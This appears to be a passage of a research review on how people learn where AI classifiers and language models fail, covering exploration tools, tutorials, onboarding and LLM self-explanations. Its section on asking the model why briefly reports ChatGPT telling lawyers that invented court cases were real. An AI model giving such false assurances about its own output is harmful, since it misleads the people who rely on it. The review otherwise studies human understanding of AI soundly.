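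Most of them dealt with this sensibly. In 61 of the 72 trials with the editor, they changed one part and changed it back before trying another. This takes only seven images, the original and one for each part. Panigrahi and colleagues suggest that interfaces should allow only one edit at a time. This would reduce the confusion but also hide any rule that depends on a combination of features, such as one that changes the model's answer only when both the wing and the head are blue.

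Participants' ratings of how well they understood the model didn't differ significantly between the four versions. The study was a limited test of their actual understanding, because the researchers asked them only which parts of the bird the explanation marked as most and least important. The versions also differed in content. For example, the heat map with a slider lacked the colour gradient of the static one. The researchers say the versions weren't directly comparable.

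### Searching for a fault with one's own questions

Control might matter more when the informative cases are rare and users have a definite guess to test. Amitai, Amir and Avni (2025) studied such a task in *ASQ-IT*, although it didn't involve a classifier. Their system explains agents trained by reinforcement learning, which learn from rewards which actions to take. The agent drove a green car on a simulated motorway, so users had to understand a sequence of actions instead of a single label.

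ASQ-IT lets users search recordings of the agent's past behaviour. A user might use its menus to ask for clips that begin with the car in lane 1 behind another car and end with it in lane 4. The software turns the request into a logical formula, searches the recordings, and plays up to four matching clips at a time. The user can then change the request. The menus allow 30,000 different requests for this motorway.

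In a first study, the researchers recruited 40 people online and analyzed answers from 38. Participants matched requests to clips and written descriptions, choosing from four options each time. On four of the six questions, about 90 percent answered correctly. Most mistakes came from confusing the positions of cars or ignoring a condition about the middle of the clip. Ordinary users can evidently learn to make such requests, but this study didn't test whether making them helped users understand the agent.

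In the second study, 13 graduate students examined a driving agent with a planted fault. It drove normally until it was in lane 2 and directly above another car on the screen, then began trying to crash. Students first watched two clips and guessed what triggered the change, then could check their guesses. Eight used ASQ-IT to do this. The other five used HIGHLIGHTS, an existing method that automatically picks out important moments, and could step through 40 clips in a fixed order.

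| | ASQ-IT | HIGHLIGHTS |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of first guesses, out of 3 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Average score of final answers, out of 3 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| Students who revised their guesses | 6 of 8 | 1 of 5 |
| Students who found the exact trigger | 4 of 8 | 1 of 5 |
| Average number of clips watched while checking | 30 | 47 |

The students with HIGHLIGHTS watched more clips but couldn't request the ones they needed. One said that even a hundred videos wouldn't help "because I need to refute". HIGHLIGHTS tended to show moments close to a crash, which didn't always include the event that caused it. A student using ASQ-IT could request clips of the car above another vehicle in lane 2, then in other lanes, and compare them.

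These numbers are too small to establish that ASQ-IT works better. If the two systems were equally good, ASQ-IT would still have at least this large an advantage in exact answers about one time in three. The students with HIGHLIGHTS also started with better guesses, so they had less room to improve. Amitai and colleagues put more weight on how the students worked, but one of the researchers sat with each student and sometimes clarified what the system could do. One student with ASQ-IT also became more confident in an answer that was only partly right.

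The fault also suited the tool unusually well. The researchers had defined it by lane and position, both of which were in the menus, and the students knew that a trigger existed. Someone studying a real image classifier may not know whether it has a consistent fault, and the feature that causes the fault may not be in any menu.

ASQ-IT has the information confound too, because its users could watch clips that the other group never saw. But the extra information was useful largely because each student could choose clips to fit a particular guess. A designer can't prepare those clips in advance without knowing what each person will suspect. Three of the eight students with ASQ-IT proposed triggers that hadn't come up earlier in the study, such as the car's speed or its regret about a previous move.

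## What wrong mental models do users form, and can guidance correct them?

People can run sensible tests on a system and still misunderstand it, as one student did in the ASQ-IT study. Some mistakes are common enough that designers could warn users about them in advance.

### Assuming that a classifier sees as people do

People who know nothing about a classifier often expect it to work the way they do, which Mueller (2020) calls "cognitive anthropomorphism" in *Cognitive Anthropomorphism of AI*. This is a reasonable first guess, since people choose the labels and the training images, but it can be wrong. For example, blur can badly impair a classifier, while a person can make out a human figure in a blurred picture without being able to see the face. Line drawings and unusual angles can also confuse classifiers, although people recognise objects from them.

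The labels can mislead as well. One popular set of 1,000 labels includes more than 100 breeds of dog but no plain "dog". A classifier trained on it has to name a breed even for a dog unlike any in its training data. An answer such as "Chesapeake Bay Retriever" makes the classifier seem precise and confident. A person who gave that answer would probably know a lot about dogs, but the classifier gave it because it had no vaguer label.

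Mueller's article is a commentary with no new experiment, and newer classifiers may handle blur and odd angles much better. But Yang and colleagues' experiment supports the general point, because people without help mostly expected the classifier to choose the label they would have chosen.

### Checking only the cases that fit

Suppose a classifier makes errors only on blurred photographs. The first few errors a user sees happen to be on dark photographs, which are often blurred too, so the user guesses that darkness causes the errors.

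| | Blurred | Sharp |
|---|---|---|
| Dark | 12 errors in 15 | 0 errors in 5 |
| Bright | 12 errors in 15 | 0 errors in 65 |

The user opens the 20 dark photographs to check the guess and finds 12 errors, which looks like strong support. Comparing dark photographs with bright ones makes the guess look even better, because the error rate is 60 percent for dark photographs and 15 percent for bright ones. The dark, sharp photographs and the bright, blurred ones count against the guess, but a user who is thinking about darkness has no particular reason to look at them separately.

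Early cases matter for the same reason. If the first errors had been bright, blurred photographs, the user would probably have noticed the blur. When a first impression influences later judgements too much, psychologists call it anchoring.

### Reading too much into an explanation

Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, published in September, observed both anchoring and selective checking in interviews with nine people who had no formal training in machine learning. A small neural network, right 73 percent of the time, scored applications for a higher credit card limit. The participants saw three explanations of one applicant's score:

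- a chart of how much each feature had raised or lowered the score
- a counterfactual with a better score
- curves showing how the score would change if one feature varied and the rest stayed the same

Participants answered four questions about each explanation, but no explanation contained all four answers. Everyone correctly read what was on the screen. When the answer wasn't there, they tended to invent a rule to work it out. All nine used the curves to rank the features by importance, and one reasoned that the feature with the steepest curve must have affected the score most. Seven assumed that the features in the counterfactual were the most important ones.

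A simple model that adds up its features shows why steepness is a poor guide:

contribution to the score = steepness × (applicant's value − average value)

Suppose a credit score rises by 2 points for each extra percentage point of bills paid on time, and by 1 point for each extra year of credit history. An applicant with an average payment record and ten more years of history than average gains 10 points from credit history and none from payment record, even though the payment curve is steeper.

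Xuan and colleagues call such explanations "leaky" because people can't judge what to conclude from them without knowing details the explanations hide. Showing all three explanations together didn't solve the problem. Participants tended to anchor on the one they found most intuitive. One participant had ranked the features from the curves, saw a similar ranking in the chart, and took this as proof that the curves could be read that way. Another couldn't make sense of the chart and kept using only the curves.

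A chatbot that answered each question with a suitable explanation didn't reliably help either, because it never told participants why the original explanation couldn't answer the question. The interviews show how people arrive at these mistakes, though nine are too few to show how common the mistakes are.

### Experts and the feeling of understanding

A related mistake is to treat an explanation of one case as an account of the whole model. Xuan and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which Chromik and colleagues found that users did this with charts of feature importance. Chromik's team argued that a simplified explanation of one decision can make people overestimate how well they understand the model, which they linked to the illusion of explanatory depth. Schuff and colleagues suspected the same illusion in their questionnaire study.

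Professionals make similar mistakes. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) observed 11 data scientists using two popular tools for understanding models, and surveyed another 197. One tool, SHAP, calculates how much each feature contributed to a prediction. The other builds models that add up a separate curve for each feature. The data scientists often trusted the tools too much and misused them.

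A later experiment, *Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024), suggests that such tools can do harm. Among 119 machine learning practitioners, those with access to interpretability tools spent about a fifth as long on the task as those without, and were 17 percent less accurate about the data and the model. The paper attributes this to bounded rationality, the idea that people with limited time and attention settle for an answer that seems good enough. A polished chart may lead them to settle too early.

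### Explanation Navigator

Xuan's team redesigned the chatbot so that it would correct the mistake before answering the question. Explanation Navigator works in four steps:

1. A language model identifies what the user wants to know.
2. It checks whether the explanation on the screen can answer that, using a written description of the explanation's purpose, how software produces it, and what nobody can conclude from it.
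3. If the explanation can't answer the question, the reply gives the reason.
4. The reply then presents another explanation that can.

For example, a user looking at the curves might ask which feature matters most. The reply would explain that a curve shows how the score changes with a feature, not how much that feature contributed to this applicant's score, and then display the chart of contributions. Ordinary code calculates the charts, so the language model can't make up their numbers.

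The researchers tested the system in an online experiment with 316 people. Each person saw one explanation, either the feature importance chart or the curves, under one of three conditions. One group had only the explanation and a short note about it. Another had a chatbot that stopped after step 3, and the third had the full system. People with a chatbot had to ask it at least five questions about each of two sample applicants.

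Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants, without the chatbot. The explanation gave enough information to answer only four of the questions. For the other six, the correct response was "cannot tell from this explanation".

| Correct responses | Explanation only | Limits explained | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chart, six unanswerable questions | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| Curves, six unanswerable questions | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |
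| Chart, four answerable questions | 67.6% | 79.2% | 80.4% |

For the curves, the full system also raised scores on the answerable questions, by 13.4 percentage points over the explanation alone. This matters because someone who always answered "cannot tell" would have got every unanswerable question right and every answerable one wrong.

These are large gains, but the test favoured the system because it asked about the kinds of mistake from the interviews that the system's written descriptions covered. People with a chatbot also spent about 16 minutes on the study, compared with ten for the others. No group used the original chatbot, so the evidence that users need to be told an explanation's limits, not just shown a better explanation, still comes from the nine interviews. The paper may also misreport the overall score for people who saw only the chart, which it gives as 49.3 percent, although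 the first column implies 44.3 percent.

A language model sorted the questions users asked in these conversations and classified 77.5 percent as requests for something the on-screen explanation couldn't provide. Users evidently want to know much more than one chart can show, so it is not surprising that they try to infer more from it.

### Tutorials

Explanation Navigator responds after a user asks a question that reveals a mistake, while tutorials are meant to prevent mistakes before people start work. Mueller describes two related designs, the experiential user guide, which Mueller and Klein proposed in 2011, and the cognitive tutorial, which Mueller and Tan discussed in 2019. In both, the designer finds where the system's behaviour differs from what people expect, then trains users on examples from either side of that boundary, whereas a conventional manual would concentrate on what the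 system does well. For instance, a tutorial on blur could show pictures in which users can still easily see a person but the classifier no longer detects one.

Lai, Liu and Tan (2020), in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, tested tutorials that instead aimed to teach people the patterns a classifier had found, so that they could use them too. The task was to tell genuine hotel reviews from fakes written by people who had never stayed at the hotel. The classifier, a support vector machine, was right 86 percent of the time. In the first experiment, 480 people on Mechanical Turk each got no tutorial, a list of guidelines, ten example reviews, or both guidelines and examples. After people judged each example, the tutorial showed the correct answer and highlighted the words that had influenced the classifier most.

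People who did any of the tutorials then judged new reviews with about 60 percent accuracy. They did better than the untrained group, but the difference was statistically significant only for the guidelines and for randomly chosen examples. Choosing examples to cover as many important words as possible, or to repeat those words at intervals, worked no better than choosing them at random. In a second experiment, people who had done a tutorial and also saw coloured highlights on the new reviews reached about 70 percent accuracy, still well below the classifier's.

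Interviews with 16 engineering students suggest an explanation. All 12 who had seen examples were confused about why particular words counted as signs of a fake, and made up reasons to help them remember. "Chicago" was a sign because people imagining a stay tend to name the city instead of specific places in it, but the examples didn't explain this.

The tutorials also showed only examples that the classifier had labelled correctly, ten in all, so people learned its patterns without seeing them fail. This gap matters more for people who need to know when to overrule a classifier. As many as 90 percent of participants who had both guidelines and examples called them useful, although they did no better than people who had random examples alone.

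### Teaching people when to use the AI

Hussein Mozannar and colleagues developed a form of training, which they call onboarding, that teaches people when to rely on an AI and when to rely on themselves. In the first version, people had to work out the lesson on their own. *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2021) used a simulated AI that answered questions about short texts. It was always right on some topics, such as music or football, and always wrong on others.

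Fifty people worked through nine questions. After each one, they saw the correct answer, the AI's answer and two contrasting examples, then wrote a rule about when to trust the AI. Only 25 worked out the correct kind of rule, even though the AI's errors followed unrealistically neat patterns. Fourteen of the 50 people in a comparison group did so after studying examples chosen by another method, without the contrasting pairs.

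The trained people who wrote accurate rules scored 62.8 out of 100 on new questions, compared with 53.5 for the rest of their group, but they may have been more careful people to begin with. The trained group as a whole scored about the same as people with no training (58.2 and 57.6), though the untrained people had the advantage of seeing the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it.

Because half the participants had missed the lesson, the next version supplied it in words. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, used it to train people to look for traffic lights in blurred road pictures with the help of an image recognition model. Software prepared the lessons as follows:

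1. Twenty-five people did the task, first alone and then with the AI. The software recorded their answers and when they chose to use the AI's.
2. For each picture, the best action was to use the AI if it was right and the person was wrong. Otherwise, the best action was to ignore it.
3. A neural network turned each picture into an embedding.
4. The software searched for a region of similar pictures where one rule, "use the AI" or "ignore the AI", would correct the most mistakes.
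5. It added that region to the list and searched again, until it had ten.
6. A language model described each region from 15 examples inside it and five outside. The software then looked for an outside picture that fitted the description and an inside one that didn't, and the language model revised its wording.

In one test of the method, each region had to contain 1 to 20 percent of the pictures, and at least 80 percent of the pictures in a region had to share the same best action. One description began as a highway at night in various weather conditions. The software then found a picture of a city street full of cars, which came close to fitting the description, and the language model eventually revised the description to specify that the highway was uncongested.

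The search in step 4 compares each rule with what people already do:

gain = mistakes with people's present habits − mistakes if they followed the rule

Here are three invented regions of 100 pictures each.

| Region | Right without the AI | AI right | Present habit | Best rule | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty roads at night | 65 | 85 | Ignore the AI | Use the AI | 20 |
| Crowded junctions | 80 | 60 | Use the AI | Ignore the AI | 20 |
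| Roads in daylight | 70 | 95 | Use the AI | Use the AI | 0 |

The AI is most accurate in daylight, but a lesson about daylight wouldn't help because people already use the AI there. The method also differs from a search for the AI's errors, because a lesson about a region where the AI often fails wouldn't help if people already ignore the AI there or do no better themselves.

In each lesson, people judged one picture and found out whether they and the AI were right. They then saw the description of the region, the recommended action, success rates for people and the AI, and a gallery of similar pictures. Lessons they got wrong came up again at the end. Each group in the main experiment had 50 people, who judged 20 pictures per condition.

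| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% |
| People alone | 78.5% |
| People with the AI, no lessons | 77.2% |
| With the AI, after practice and feedback only | 80.4% |
| With the AI, after full lessons | 82.6% |
| With the AI, after full lessons and with live recommendations | 79.9% |

The full lessons raised accuracy by 5.4 points, and people who had taken them did better than either people or the AI alone. But it isn't clear that the regions and descriptions were responsible. The practice group judged examples from Domino, the slice discovery algorithm discussed earlier, and got feedback without learning about the regions. Full lessons led to only 2.2 points higher accuracy than practice, and given the standard errors, the true difference could be anywhere from about −1.6 to +6 points. The two kinds of training may therefore have worked equally well, and familiarity with the task could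 explain the improvement. Mozannar and colleagues argue that it doesn't because practice alone didn't produce a statistically significant gain, but that doesn't show that the full lessons worked better than practice.

The lessons made no difference in a second task, where people answered multiple-choice questions with help from GPT-3.5, an older language model. People scored 74.4 percent with the lessons and 75.0 percent without them. The AI was about 20 points more accurate than people working alone, and its short explanations often made its uncertainty obvious, so the lessons may have had little to add.

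### Telling people where a classifier fails

A much simpler approach is to put a warning beside the relevant cases. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested this with 225 people on Mechanical Turk. The tasks were to spot fake hotel reviews and to identify satellite images and birds. Participants worked alone, with an AI, or with an AI and warnings about its behavior, such as "the AI confuses these two kinds of woodpecker 80 percent of the time".

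The AI was a mock-up. Each person judged 30 cases, and the AI was right on 19 of the 20 ordinary cases but only 3 of the 10 from two problem groups. The warnings appeared only with the problem groups.

For reviews and birds, people who had the AI and warnings were more accurate than people working alone. They were not clearly more accurate overall than people who had the AI without warnings, so it is uncertain whether the warnings themselves helped. For satellite images, people working alone were about 90 percent accurate, and neither the AI nor the warnings improved on that.

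The best evidence for warnings comes from the woodpecker task. People could tell the two species apart on their own, did worse when they saw the AI's labels, which were often wrong, and recovered when they also saw the warning. In the review task, warnings didn't improve accuracy on the problem cases. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that people didn't know whether to overrule the AI. Yet for reviews with more than three exclamation marks, the warning gave the AI's accuracy as 20 percent. There were only two labels, so people who always chose the opposite of the AI's label on these reviews would have been right 80 percent of the time. An instruction to choose the other label may help people more than the percentage does.

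### Exploration or guidance?

*Harnessing Explanations to Bridge AI and Humans* (Lai, Carton and Tan, 2020) proposes both tutorials and interactive tools to improve mental models. None of these experiments directly compared free exploration with a tutorial, but the two have different drawbacks.

Guidance saves users time, but somebody has to find the errors first. Cabrera and colleagues rely on developers or testers to know where the classifier fails. Mozannar's software can find the regions automatically, but it needs pictures with correct labels and records of what people did with and without the AI. If the classifier changes, or new users have different habits, somebody has to redo some of that work. Even Explanation Navigator needs somebody to write down what each kind of explanation can't show.

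Guidance can also be wrong. Many of the error descriptions that Johnson and colleagues checked were inaccurate. If a training course tells users that darkness causes a classifier's errors, they may stop looking for other causes, such as blur, which they might still have noticed if darkness were only their own suspicion. Course writers should therefore test such explanations on new cases before teaching them.

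Exploration doesn't require a list of known errors and can reveal unexpected ones, such as the influence of the officer's identity in the What-If Tool example. But each user has to spend time on it and think of a good test, and many will miss even a simple pattern, as half of Mozannar's participants did. That effort is easier to justify for a few people who study a classifier before release than for every guard who receives its alerts. If the people studying the Kenwood detector had found that it often mistook crisp packets for guns, they could have told the guards in one sentence.

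Guards would still come across errors that the sentence didn't cover. Lai and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches in a tutorial that asks people for their own theory about a pattern and lets them check it against the model. In the hotel study, this would have let people test the reasons they made up for the highlighted words.

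## What changes when the system produces text instead of labels?

The loan officer in the earlier example could test a guess in one step, because the classifier had only two possible answers and always gave the same answer to the same application. A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, can usually give many different replies to the same prompt, because it builds each reply piece by piece and chooses each piece partly at random. Two replies can also differ in so many ways that the user has to decide which differences matter.

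### Language models as classifiers

The earlier designs carry over best when the prompt asks for one of a few answers, such as "true" or "false". Users can then predict the answer, change the case and see whether the answer changes. But the wording and layout of the instructions are also part of the input, and trivial changes to them can have large effects. In *What's the Difference?*, Hedderich, Wang and colleagues (2025) put 500 opinion questions to a language model and varied only the formatting. About half the answers agreed with the opinion when the prompt used a line break as the separator or had extra white space, but 92 percent disagreed when the separator was a double bar.

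Someone who studies the errors of a prompted classifier is learning about one version of the prompt as well as about the model. If a colleague later tidies the prompt's layout, the user's mental model may no longer be accurate, even though the model and the questions are the same.

### Deciding what counts as a difference

When a model writes free text, one edit to the prompt can change many things at once. Hedderich and colleagues had Llama 2, an older model from Meta, write 500 short stories about a doctor's day. Among the stories that made the doctor's gender clear, 73 percent were about a woman. When the prompt named the doctor Dr. Smith, the doctor was a man in 499 of 500 stories. The phrases "general practitioner" and "small town" also became about five times as common. A user who checked only the doctor's gender would have missed these other changes.

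It isn't always clear whether two texts are similar. Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond One Output*, interviewed 13 researchers who work with language models. One had asked for stories about a boy and his pet. The plots varied, but the stories were all about a boy named Joe and a dog named Fido. She wondered whether that made them similar, which depends on what the stories are for.

Random variation adds to the problem. Reif and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues watched people write prompts. Many drew conclusions from a single reply, either stopping as soon as they saw the behaviour they wanted or giving up on a promising prompt after one failure.

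### Comparing many replies

The obvious remedy is to look at more replies, but fifty similar texts are tiring to read. Gero, Swoopes and colleagues (2024), in *Supporting Sensemaking of Large Language Model Outputs at Scale*, built an interface that shows the replies in full and marks how they relate. One view highlights phrases that recur word for word, and another highlights words that are distinctive of one reply. A third groups sentences that do the same job in different replies:

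1. The software compares every pair of sentences by counting the words they share, relative to their combined length.
2. Starting with the most similar pair, it puts two sentences in the same group if they also come at a similar point in their replies.
3. It keeps merging groups as long as at least 70 percent of the sentences in a group come from different replies.

The interface can colour groups of similar sentences in a grid of replies, or list each group's sentences one below another with the repeated words in grey. A sentence that belongs to no group is probably unusual.

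Twenty-four graduate students tried both this interface and a plain list. The interface made no clear difference when they chose and edited one of nine emails. When they compared 25 replies from GPT-3.5 with 25 from GPT-4, they listed more differences using the interface, but also worked slightly longer (9.7 minutes versus 8.8). Gero and colleagues counted these differences but had no known answer to check them against.

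They also watched people use the interface for their own work. One person found that a prompt failed once in 50 replies, and that failure would have broken the web application she was planning. If a prompt fails 2 percent of the time, there is a 90 percent chance of seeing no failure in five replies, and still a 36 percent chance of seeing none in 50.

A longer list of differences isn't necessarily better, because people also find patterns in random variation. Hedderich and colleagues asked 50 people recruited online to compare two groups of ten short texts by GPT-4o-mini. In one task, the only systematic difference, by design, was the crops on a farm, with corn in one group and maize and beans in the other. Without help, 25 percent of people found it, while 54 percent reported other differences that weren't systematic. In an easier task, fewer than 60 percent noticed that the doctors in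 the two groups differed in gender.

Their tool, Spotlight, searches large sets of replies for combinations of words that are systematically more common in one set. People who saw its output found the crops and the gender more often. The test was generous, because the hint for the farm task, "maize, beans", was nearly the answer. The number of replies the tool needs may be more informative. In a test with planted differences, the researchers' chosen search method could detect a rise in male doctors from 50 to 80 percent with 50 stories per group, but not with ten. Someone who reads ten replies to each prompt may have too little evidence to notice such a difference.

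Reif and colleagues replaced the list with a graph. Their tool, GROVE, lays out the words of each reply from left to right and merges words that several replies share. Suppose one reply begins "Elara was a botanist" and another "Finchley was an engineer". Both pass through "was", so a reader could trace a path from "Elara" to "engineer", although no reply made Elara an engineer. GROVE therefore draws each reply as its own continuous line.

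In three online experiments, people answered questions about descriptions of monsters and places for a fantasy game, using the graph for one set and a plain list for the other.

| Task | People in the analysis | More accurate with | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say which of two sets is more varied | 36 | Graph | 12 points |
| Answer questions about 20 replies to one prompt | 26 | List | 6 points |
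| Find differences between two prompts, with 20 replies each | 40 | List | 10 points |

The graph helped participants in only one task, and the answers used to score that task are questionable. Reif and colleagues treated the set of replies generated at the higher temperature as the more varied one. A higher temperature makes a model's choices more random, but that doesn't guarantee more varied content, and the two settings differed by only 0.1. In the paper's example, a model asked for a Greek god kept naming Zeus at temperatures from 0.1 to 0.9, and only the phrasing changed. Participants in all three experiments thought the graph was better for understanding the range of replies, including in the two tasks where they did worse with it.

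Companies that develop models may need to compare replies to thousands of prompts, too many to read. *LLM Comparator* (Kahng, Wexler and colleagues, 2024) describes a Google tool for this. A third language model judges which of two models replied better to each prompt, and gives reasons. The tool shows how often each model wins on each kind of prompt, groups the judge's reasons into themes, and counts phrases that one model uses much more than the other.

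Six Google employees used it on their own data. One noticed that their model had answered a coding question with code alone, while the other model also gave an explanation. They filtered for coding prompts and found several similar cases. This is a reasonable way to develop a guess, but the study didn't measure whether such guesses were correct. The reasons also come from the judge, which can be wrong. One employee dealt with this by hiding the judge's scores and trying to predict them, which is forward simulation of the judge.

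Newer tools compare parts of replies instead of whole ones. *LLMartini* (2025) splits several models' replies into segments by meaning so that users can combine the best parts. Its user study reported that this took less time and mental effort than conventional methods, but that doesn't show that users understood the models better. *Evalet* (2025) extracts fragments according to what they do in the text and maps them across many replies. *Diagnosing Failure Patterns in Large Language Models* (Beekman, 2026) found that eight practitioners relied heavily on comparing runs to test their hypotheses, but that too little guidance on interpreting the results limited their progress.

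### Asking the model why

Users can also ask a language model to explain its answer. Researchers often call the result a "self-explanation", which means nearly the opposite of a learner's self-explanation. The model generates it in the same way as any other text, without access to a record of the training data or calculations behind the first answer. *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (Sarkar, 2024) therefore argues that it isn't a report of how the model reached that answer. New York lawyers who submitted invented court cases to a judge had checked them by asking ChatGPT, which replied that the cases were real and could be found in legal databases.

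An explanation can be wrong about how a model works and still help people predict what the model will do, if it states a rule that the model tends to follow. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested this with 28 volunteers and 50 of GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no general-knowledge questions. Participants saw a question and GPT-4's answer, then predicted how it would answer a changed version of the question. They did this first without GPT-4's explanation of its original answer and then with it.

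| How the question changed | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A quantity changed, such as "all" to "some" | 82% | 84% |
| Supporting facts added | 76% | 82% |
| A key term replaced by a related one | 76% | 80% |
| An assumption reversed | 36% | 40% |
| Rewritten by a language model (average of three models) | 53% | 53% |
| All changes | 61.4% | 63.4% |

The overall gain of two percentage points was measured on about 700 predictions in each condition, so it could easily be due to chance. People's average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Some of that rise may have come from practice, since people always saw the explanations second, but the explanations seem to have increased people's confidence in predicting GPT-4 much more than their accuracy.

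Participants' notes suggest that the explanations helped when they stated a criterion that also applied to the new question, but not when they contained a convincing detail that was irrelevant to it. For example, one participant read that carrying mail was less dangerous than certain other jobs, and wrongly inferred how GPT-4 would answer a question about police officers.

Hong and Roth also had two language models make predictions in place of people, using explanations from GPT-4 and two other models. Explanations raised the weaker predictor's accuracy by about 31 points and the stronger predictor's by about 15. On questions that people also answered, the AI predictions matched theirs only about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. A study that used only AI participants would have greatly overstated how much these explanations help people.

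### Changing the prompt and counting

A more direct way to check an explanation is to remove the supposed cause and see whether the behaviour stops. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, automated this in a system called CHIVE:

1. The software collects 30 replies to each prompt, and an AI model looks for unexpected behaviour in them.
2. The AI model writes one yes-or-no question that identifies the behaviour, and this question stays the same from then on.
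3. An AI agent edits the prompt in various ways and collects 30 new replies after each edit.
4. Another model answers the question for every reply, which gives the rate of the behaviour before and after each edit.
5. A final check scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

The fixed question in effect turns the text generator back into a two-label classifier. This makes the earlier what-if methods usable again, but it leaves out everything else the edit changed.

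In one case, a user asked Gemma-3-27B, a model from Google, to explain an animation script. The script contained a function called randomNum, with inputs named "max" and "min". If "max" is 10 and "min" is 2, the function picks a random whole number from 0 to 9 (one less than "max") and adds 2, so the result is between 2 and 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, as if "max" were the upper limit of the result.

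It misstated the range in 26 of 30 replies. When the agent renamed the inputs "a" and "b" and changed nothing else, the error appeared in only 1 of 30. The error also occurred with the names "upper" and "lower" but not with "multiplier" and "offset", which supports the explanation that misleading names cause it.

Karvonen and colleagues turned such experiments into claims that an edit changes the rate by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and left out everything in between. They used this wide gap because rates vary randomly between samples. If a behaviour occurs in half of all replies and an edit has no effect on it, two sets of 30 replies will differ by more than 15 points about a quarter of the time, but almost never by 50. They also removed claims where the edit changed several things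 at once or the result didn't recur in a second run.

Models trained on these results learned to predict whether an edit would change their own behaviour, but a different model trained on the same records predicted it equally well. The models showed no sign of special access to their own workings, which fits Sarkar's argument, though the test involved only two small models. When a model was trained to write full explanations, they helped weaker AI predictors but misled stronger ones, because the explanations were specific, confident and often wrong. No people took part, so it isn't known whether explanations from CHIVE would help a human user.

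### Trying one edit once

Most users see something they dislike, change the prompt, and run it again instead of collecting 30 replies. If the behaviour occurs half the time whatever they do, it will disappear after half of their useless edits. Someone who tries three such edits has an 88 percent chance of seeing the behaviour disappear at least once, and will probably remember that edit as the solution.

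A single try can also hide a real improvement. An edit that cuts the rate of a behaviour from 80 to 30 percent would count as a true claim in CHIVE. But the behaviour would still appear in the first new reply 30 percent of the time, and the user may then abandon the edit.

Generating ten replies to each version of the prompt would be much safer. If a behaviour occurs half the time, an edit with no effect would then produce a gap of 50 points or more only about 4 percent of the time. The original prompt also needs ten replies because the one that caught the user's attention may have been unusual. Detecting smaller effects or rarer behaviours takes more replies, and the user should decide what to count before reading them.

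## Does exploring a classifier lead people to rely on it appropriately?

A security guard who has explored a gun detector might know that it often mistakes crisp packets for guns. Four things have to happen before this knowledge prevents a needless call to the police:

1. The guard learns where the detector goes wrong.
2. The guard recognises that a new alert is that kind of case.
3. The guard has a better answer than the detector's.
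4. The guard acts on it.

If each of the four steps succeeds 80 percent of the time once the earlier ones have, the guard corrects only about 41 percent of the detector's errors (0.8⁴). So when an experiment finds that exploration didn't improve decisions, people may still have learned where the classifier fails but have no better answer of their own.

A classifier's mistake is easier to correct when there are only two labels, because someone who is sure that "gun" is wrong knows the right label. Someone who rejects one of ten leaf species still has nine to choose from.

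### Learning where a classifier fails

Some classifiers' errors are easier for people to learn than others'. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) studied this with a game on Mechanical Turk. Players watched objects pass along an assembly line and judged whether each was defective, with advice from a simulated AI called Marvin. They could accept Marvin's answer or press a button that worked out the right one. Defects followed a randomly generated rule that players weren't meant to learn, so they could score well only by learning when Marvin was wrong.

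Accepting a correct answer earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and pressing the button earned nothing. If *p* is the chance that Marvin is right, accepting pays off only when:

4*p* − 16(1 − *p*) > 0, or *p* > 0.8

In one version, Marvin failed only on small circles. One player first learned to distrust small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones before working out that colour didn't matter. Players earned more when Marvin's errors followed one rule, such as "red and square", than when they followed two, such as "red and square, or small and circular". They generally earned less when the objects had more features.

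Players found irregular errors the hardest to learn. When Marvin failed on 85 percent of the objects that fitted the rule and on no others, players' choices improved with practice. When it also failed on 15 percent of the other objects, the share of players who made the best choice stayed close to half.

The payoffs may explain part of this. In the harder version, accepting Marvin's answer on an object outside the rule earned an average of only 1 cent (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16), compared with 4 cents when Marvin never failed on such objects. Players therefore had less to gain from learning the rule, and an occasional 16-cent loss may have discouraged some of them.

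Bansal and colleagues conclude that a slightly less accurate AI can be the better partner if its errors are easier to predict. Suppose one classifier labels 92 percent of pictures correctly and its errors have no pattern. Guards who can't tell which labels are wrong can do no better than accept them all, and will be right 92 percent of the time. Another classifier is right on 88 percent, but all its errors are on night pictures, which make up a fifth of the total. If guards accept its labels for the daytime pictures, judge the night pictures themselves and get 90 percent of those right, they will be right on 98 percent overall.

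This was easier in the game than it usually is, because the button always supplied a better answer and players could see the features that defined Marvin's errors. Each version had only 25 players, and the researchers removed the lowest-scoring quarter to exclude people who weren't trying. This may also have removed some who tried but failed to learn.

*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021), a review of work in DARPA's programme, describes a similar result from a combat game. It gives the example of an AI that stopped attacking if there was an enemy in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of soldiers. People with better mental models of the AI were better at choosing when to use it. They could also lure enemies out of that corner before switching it on, much as someone who knows that a classifier fails on dark photographs could retake one with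 a flash. But skilful players may simply have been better at both understanding the AI and winning the game.

A good mental model can also become outdated when the AI is updated. In an earlier experiment that Bansal and colleagues cite, people could do worse with a more accurate version of the AI if it failed on cases where they had learned to trust the old one.

### Testing a classifier without learning whether it is right

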